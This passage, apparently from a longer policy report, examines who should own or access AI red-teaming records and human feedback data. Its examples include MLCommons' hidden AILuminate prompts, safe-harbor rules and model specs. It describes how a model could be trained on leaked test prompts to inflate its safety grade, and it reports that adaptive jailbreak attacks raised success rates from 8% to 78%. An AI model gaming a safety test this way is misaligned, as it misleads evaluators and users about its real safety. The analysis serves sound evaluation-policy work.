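| Delayed publication | The tester and the developer, who agree on a date | Anyone, but only after that date | Attacks that still work after the fix, or work on other models |
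| Access for vetted researchers | Usually the developer, though a regulator or independent panel could choose | Approved researchers, and the public if they are free to publish | Whatever an approved researcher copies or loses |
| A shared body with hidden tests | The body, under rules its members accept | The body's staff; the public sees grades | The tests, which developers could then train on |

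The practice of delaying publication comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes later, often after 90 days. Johnson reports that, in its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. Anthropic also tells them not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notifying the company.

Without a deadline, a developer could keep asking for more time. But deadlines work less well for models than for ordinary software, because a programmer can often correct the faulty code, whereas retraining a model may only make an attack succeed less often. When the deadline arrives, the tester could publish the type of failure, how often it occurred and what the developer did about it, but withhold the exact wording of the attack.

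Vetted researchers can find problems that developers have missed. According to Johnson's article, OpenAI and Anthropic said that government researchers given access to their models found previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques. But testers who depend on a developer for future access have a reason to be lenient. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead, and the developer could object to anyone with a conflict of interest or a record of careless security.

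### How hidden tests work

AILuminate is a safety test run by MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes people from universities and companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Half are for practice and half form the official test, with both halves drawn at random from the same pool.

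MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret. Ghosh and colleagues say that it published a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request, although MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public. MLCommons also keeps secret the details of the software that marks the answers, because a developer could use that software as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model. Three suppliers wrote the prompts, but MLCommons, the shared body that holds them, also owns them.

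The main grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system:

S* = (chatbot's share of unsafe answers) / (reference system's share)

A chatbot gets "Good" if its share of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's, and "Fair" if it is from 1.5 up to 3 times. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts and a chatbot to 2%, the chatbot gets "Fair". Suppose half of the official prompts then leak and the developer trains the chatbot to refuse only those. Its unsafe share falls to 1% and its grade rises to "Good", but it gives as many harmful answers to new requests as before.

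MLCommons keeps reserve prompts partly to catch this. If it tried 1,000 fresh prompts on the same chatbot, it would see about 20 unsafe answers instead of the 10 expected from the official score, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. It also prohibits training for the test and can permanently ban a system for violations.

The public has to trust MLCommons to run all this fairly. The benchmark's main contributors include employees of NVIDIA, Meta and Google. Companies that sponsored the work could also have their models included in the first results. These ties are a good reason to let an outside auditor check who has seen the official prompts, though they are not evidence that any developer has.

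A good grade is also weak evidence that a model can resist determined attackers. AILuminate's main test uses single messages from people who ask directly or know only the basics of AI safety. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval let software adapt its attacks to a model's answers, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on others. Developers would therefore still need to test models live, even if they all shared their old records.

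MLCommons has a separate draft test for jailbreaks. It keeps the specific attacks secret for security, and it publishes the results without naming the models. Withholding the names has more to do with the test being unfinished, since its scoring is not yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. If a finished version still withheld them, a hospital choosing a chatbot could not learn which one had failed.

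### What independent testers can claim

An independent tester has a stronger claim to a red-teaming record than a paid rater does, because nobody commissioned the work and the tester chose the question, wrote the messages and perhaps paid for the account. But the developer can close that account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

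*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers promise not to close the accounts of people doing research in good faith and in the public interest, and not to take legal action against those who also follow established rules for disclosing flaws. The most important condition is that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise a developer could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

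Part of this now exists. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the department's policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne's promise is voluntary, and because it covers only authorised research, companies keep some control over who is protected.

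Payment is simpler. OpenAI's bug bounty rewards people who report security flaws. A fee on delivery suits red-teaming records better than a royalty, because they lose much of their value once the developer has fixed the problem. But the fee should not buy permanent silence, or a developer could use it to hide an embarrassing result.

A developer could easily credit the tester by name when it announces the fix, unless the tester would rather stay anonymous. Anthropic identified the workers in its 2022 release only by number, which protected people who had written vile things as part of the job. A researcher building a career may prefer to be named.

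### Ownership or controlled access

The best security argument for leaving the records with the developer is that every extra copy could leak. If each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the records in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of six holders leaks them is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A central collection of several developers' weaknesses would also be an attractive target, as Mercor was.

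This argument supports keeping few copies, but many researchers could still use a single copy on a secure server like DATALOG's. The developer would keep the copy it needs to make repairs. It could also publish how many attacks succeeded, how serious they were and when it fixed the flaws they exposed, without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

Security concerns justify strict control over who can read red-teaming records, but not exclusive ownership by the developer. A developer knows most about what an attack could do, so it should be able to ask for a delay in sharing them. But it also has the most to lose if people learn that an attack succeeded, so someone without that interest, such as a regulator or an independent panel, should be able to overrule it.

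Some records, such as one containing usable instructions for a weapon, would stay dangerous even after every developer had fixed its models. Developers need not publish these, even after a delay. An outside expert could confirm that the attack succeeded and how serious the answer was. The developer could then delete the answer and keep the score for its seriousness.

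## Whether control of human feedback still gives control of models

Who owns human ratings matters less if developers can train models without them. A developer can now have another model judge the answers, often against written principles, or have a program check them. If machines supply most of the judgements, a cooperative, a trust or an open project could control all the human ratings and still have very little influence over the models.

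### Training with fewer human judgements

AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. The developer gives the model a prompt and two answers, asks which is better, and trains on the choice as it would on a person's. This can influence almost anything a rater could judge, including tone, helpfulness and caution. But the judging model's preferences come from its training, often on earlier human ratings, and carry over to the model being trained. OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build competing ones also limits who can use its models as judges.

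In Anthropic's version of constitutional training, a model uses written principles to critique and revise its own answers, so the company doesn't rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also uses its constitution to create training data and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The method suits values that people can put into words, such as honesty or balance. A developer that wanted its chatbot to stop recommending veganism could rewrite one of the principles and have a model rejudge a million answers without hiring human raters.

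Automatic checks reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example that a sum is correct or that code passes its tests. They work well for skills with clear right answers and for instructions that a program can verify. Lambert's examples include a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A program can check the first letters, but it can't determine whether the poem is good or whether a chatbot should advise people to give up beef.

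### How much human feedback developers still use

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the leading developers' latest models is not publicly known, and expects the share of AI feedback to grow.

Developers still spend heavily on human data. Mercor's reported revenue implies that they paid this one vendor about $560 million in the first half of 2026. But they buy more than ratings. According to Lambert, the other main kinds of human data today are prompts, which determine the subjects a model learns about, and tasks at the limit of what models can do. A physicist who writes a hard problem with a checkable answer is helping to replace raters, so spending on people could rise while ratings become less important.

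A public project gives a clearer view of how human and machine judgements can work together. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and sorted them in several steps:

1. People checked some of the comparisons under a detailed protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves.
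2. Language models labelled more comparisons, with similar human-checked ones in front of them as examples.
3. The team trained a reward model on the machines' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new comparisons like those it got wrong.
4. After eight rounds, the team had about a million comparisons, some labelled by people and others by machines.
5. Machines alone sorted the tens of millions that remained. One of the tools they used was a reward model trained only on human-checked comparisons.

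The team kept 26 million comparisons, so the number people had checked was less than 4% of that total. On seven tests, the best reward model trained on this data beat every earlier open reward model, including some almost nine times its size.

The human checks had a large effect relative to their number. In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data by people raised the average test score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their result by 0.9 points.

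The instructions mattered too. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while people with the full protocol and tools raised it by 3.2. Part of the difference came from notes a language model had drafted on what a good answer should contain. Owning these people's judgments would therefore have been worth much less than controlling the protocol.

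The language models in this experiment date from 2025 at the latest, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' limits may explain why they achieved so little alone. Stronger judges might need less human help. Still, the project is good evidence that a small set of careful judgements can steer a much larger set of machine-made ones. The team that ran the process had this influence, and the people who had made the public comparisons had no say in the process.

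### Why old comparisons lose value

A comparison records which of two specific answers somebody preferred. Both may have been bad, since, as Lambert notes, the preferred answer is often just the better of those on offer. Improved models may never produce either answer again.

Suppose that in 2023 raters compared a rude answer about beef with a polite one, and 90% chose the polite one. The reward model would learn to score the polite one much higher. A newer model then writes two polite answers, one with a longer discussion of animal suffering. The old ratings don't show which one people would prefer. If the reward model scored them 0.1 apart, it would predict that about 52% of people prefer the higher-scored answer, even if 70% would choose the one with the shorter discussion. The developer would have to ask people again, which is why it wants feedback on its own model's recent answers.

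Old comparisons can still be used to train a new reward model, though, if somebody pays to recheck them. Liu and colleagues worked entirely from second-hand data. Training on 12 million extra comparisons without checking them failed to beat the team's starting model, but training on checked ones steadily improved the results. Reversing the labels on comparisons that the checking process had rejected helped further.

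Other parts of the record last longer than the ranking.

| Part of the record | What keeps it useful | What makes it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of two answers | It shows what people preferred at the time | New models stop giving answers like these |
| Prompt | People keep asking about beef, and a developer can collect new answers | People start using chatbots for different things |
| Rater's reason | "Gives the pros and cons" can become a test for any later answer | Every new model passes that test |
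| Rater's code and background | Researchers can recount the ratings by group, or the vendor can ask the same person again | The rater leaves, or asks the vendor to delete the link |
| Test set | It shows whether a new model still agrees with people | Developers train on it, or people's views change |

### Where developers now write down their values

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

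OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the limits and trains models to respect them. Developers who build on its models can direct them within those limits, and users have whatever freedom remains (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The public has no vote on the text. In October the company asked the public where they disagreed with the new version (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

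Edits to a model's spec can change what the model values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old one. OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. It had also cut back sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI called this removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI could have made all these edits no matter who owned the human ratings used to train its models.

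*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for its Claude models, as does the version on Anthropic's website. All other guidance must fit the constitution. If Anthropic, its customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes make the final decision. The company expects to revise the text and may have to change its decisions to comply with regulation.

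Sixteen named outsiders, including a bishop, gave detailed comments on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Several Claude models also commented and wrote first drafts of some passages, so models now help write the principles that Anthropic uses to train them. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* proposes that Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, the main author, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the text, and say publicly if it overrules either. This would restrain the company a little but give the public no part in the decision.

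Anthropic gave up its rights in the text of Claude's constitution, so anyone can copy, change and use it without permission. Anthropic lost no control over Claude by doing this, because it still decides which text to train Claude on. Publishing a set of ratings could likewise have little effect on who controls a model.

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, notes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a finished model, can change rapidly. A developer could use one to tell its chatbot to avoid moral advice about food, and the ratings behind the chatbot's earlier answers would then matter much less.

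### Whether written principles still need people

The usual reply to sceptics is that principles need interpretation. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a national constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to settle the hard ones. It adds that intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another. Two people could both want a chatbot to be honest and caring but disagree about whether an answer on beef should describe a slaughterhouse.

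The constitution leaves even more to interpretation, since Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Askell and colleagues hope for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". A model can guess whether cattle farmers and vegans are comfortable with an answer, but someone has to check the guess by asking them.

OpenAI's tests provide some evidence for this reply. The company uses a model to grade whether other models comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI found that grading was more accurate when the grader also had a short note for each prompt on what counts as compliance than when it had the Spec alone. A person had to write or check each note, and at least one researcher also reviewed each prompt.

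A document can also leave the hard cases open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do when values conflict. Whoever writes the grading notes or picks the training examples may then decide those cases, with less public attention than the document gets. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Finding such failures takes testing, and people have to decide what counts as a failure.

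All this is good evidence that human judgement is still necessary, but weaker evidence against the sceptic's point about ownership, because a developer can get much of the judgement it needs from its own staff. The researchers who reviewed OpenAI's test prompts didn't represent the public, and no cooperative or trust could have stopped their work by withholding ratings.

How far a model can replace human raters also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. A model can apply the designers' judgement, perhaps more consistently than a tired rater. It can also supply evidence about facts and predict public opinion, though its predictions need checking against real people's views. But it cannot have the authority of a representative panel, because that authority comes from the people who take part.

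In a passage of its document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its model not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A developer would make the same mistake on a much larger scale if it had a model predict how the public would vote on the beef question and then announced that the public had decided.

### What a cooperative, a trust or an open pool could still control

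The owner of existing ratings can sell, withhold or publish them, but they lose value as models change. The ongoing feedback process keeps its value, and whoever runs it chooses the next questions, who answers them, what the principles mean in hard cases, and what standard a new model must meet.

For the invented nurses' cooperative, this favours selling a service over collecting royalties. Suppose it earns $200,000 from licences in the first year, and that income halves each year as the ratings age. It would earn $350,000 over three years. A contract to test new models for $200,000 a year would bring in $600,000 in that time, but the nurses would have to keep working, perhaps by writing criteria for safe advice and checking the AI judge's decisions. A developer that once needed 200 nurses to rate answers might also need only 20 to check an AI judge. Those 20 could bargain hard, but the other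 180 would lose the work.

AI feedback would further weaken a public trust's threat to withhold ratings, but the trust could use its secret ratings to check developers' AI judges. Suppose 500 fresh human judgements show that a developer's AI judge agrees with a representative panel 90% of the time. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall to 85% with the next model would be hard to explain by chance. Even at $100 per judgement, the test would cost $50,000, a tenth of Lambert's smaller contract, so the trust could afford to repeat it for every major model. The trust would also need the right to see changes to the principles and grading notes before they took effect, and a law requiring the developer to respond to bad results.

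An open pool would do best to focus on prompts, reasons and criteria, and to recheck old rankings before relying on them. It would need regular funding to collect answers from new models and to keep asking people about them. Its public tests would soon end up in training data, so it would have to keep writing new ones. Its members could also take Anthropic's constitution, rewrite the parts they disagreed with and use the result to train an open model. They would then control that model's values but still have no say over Claude.
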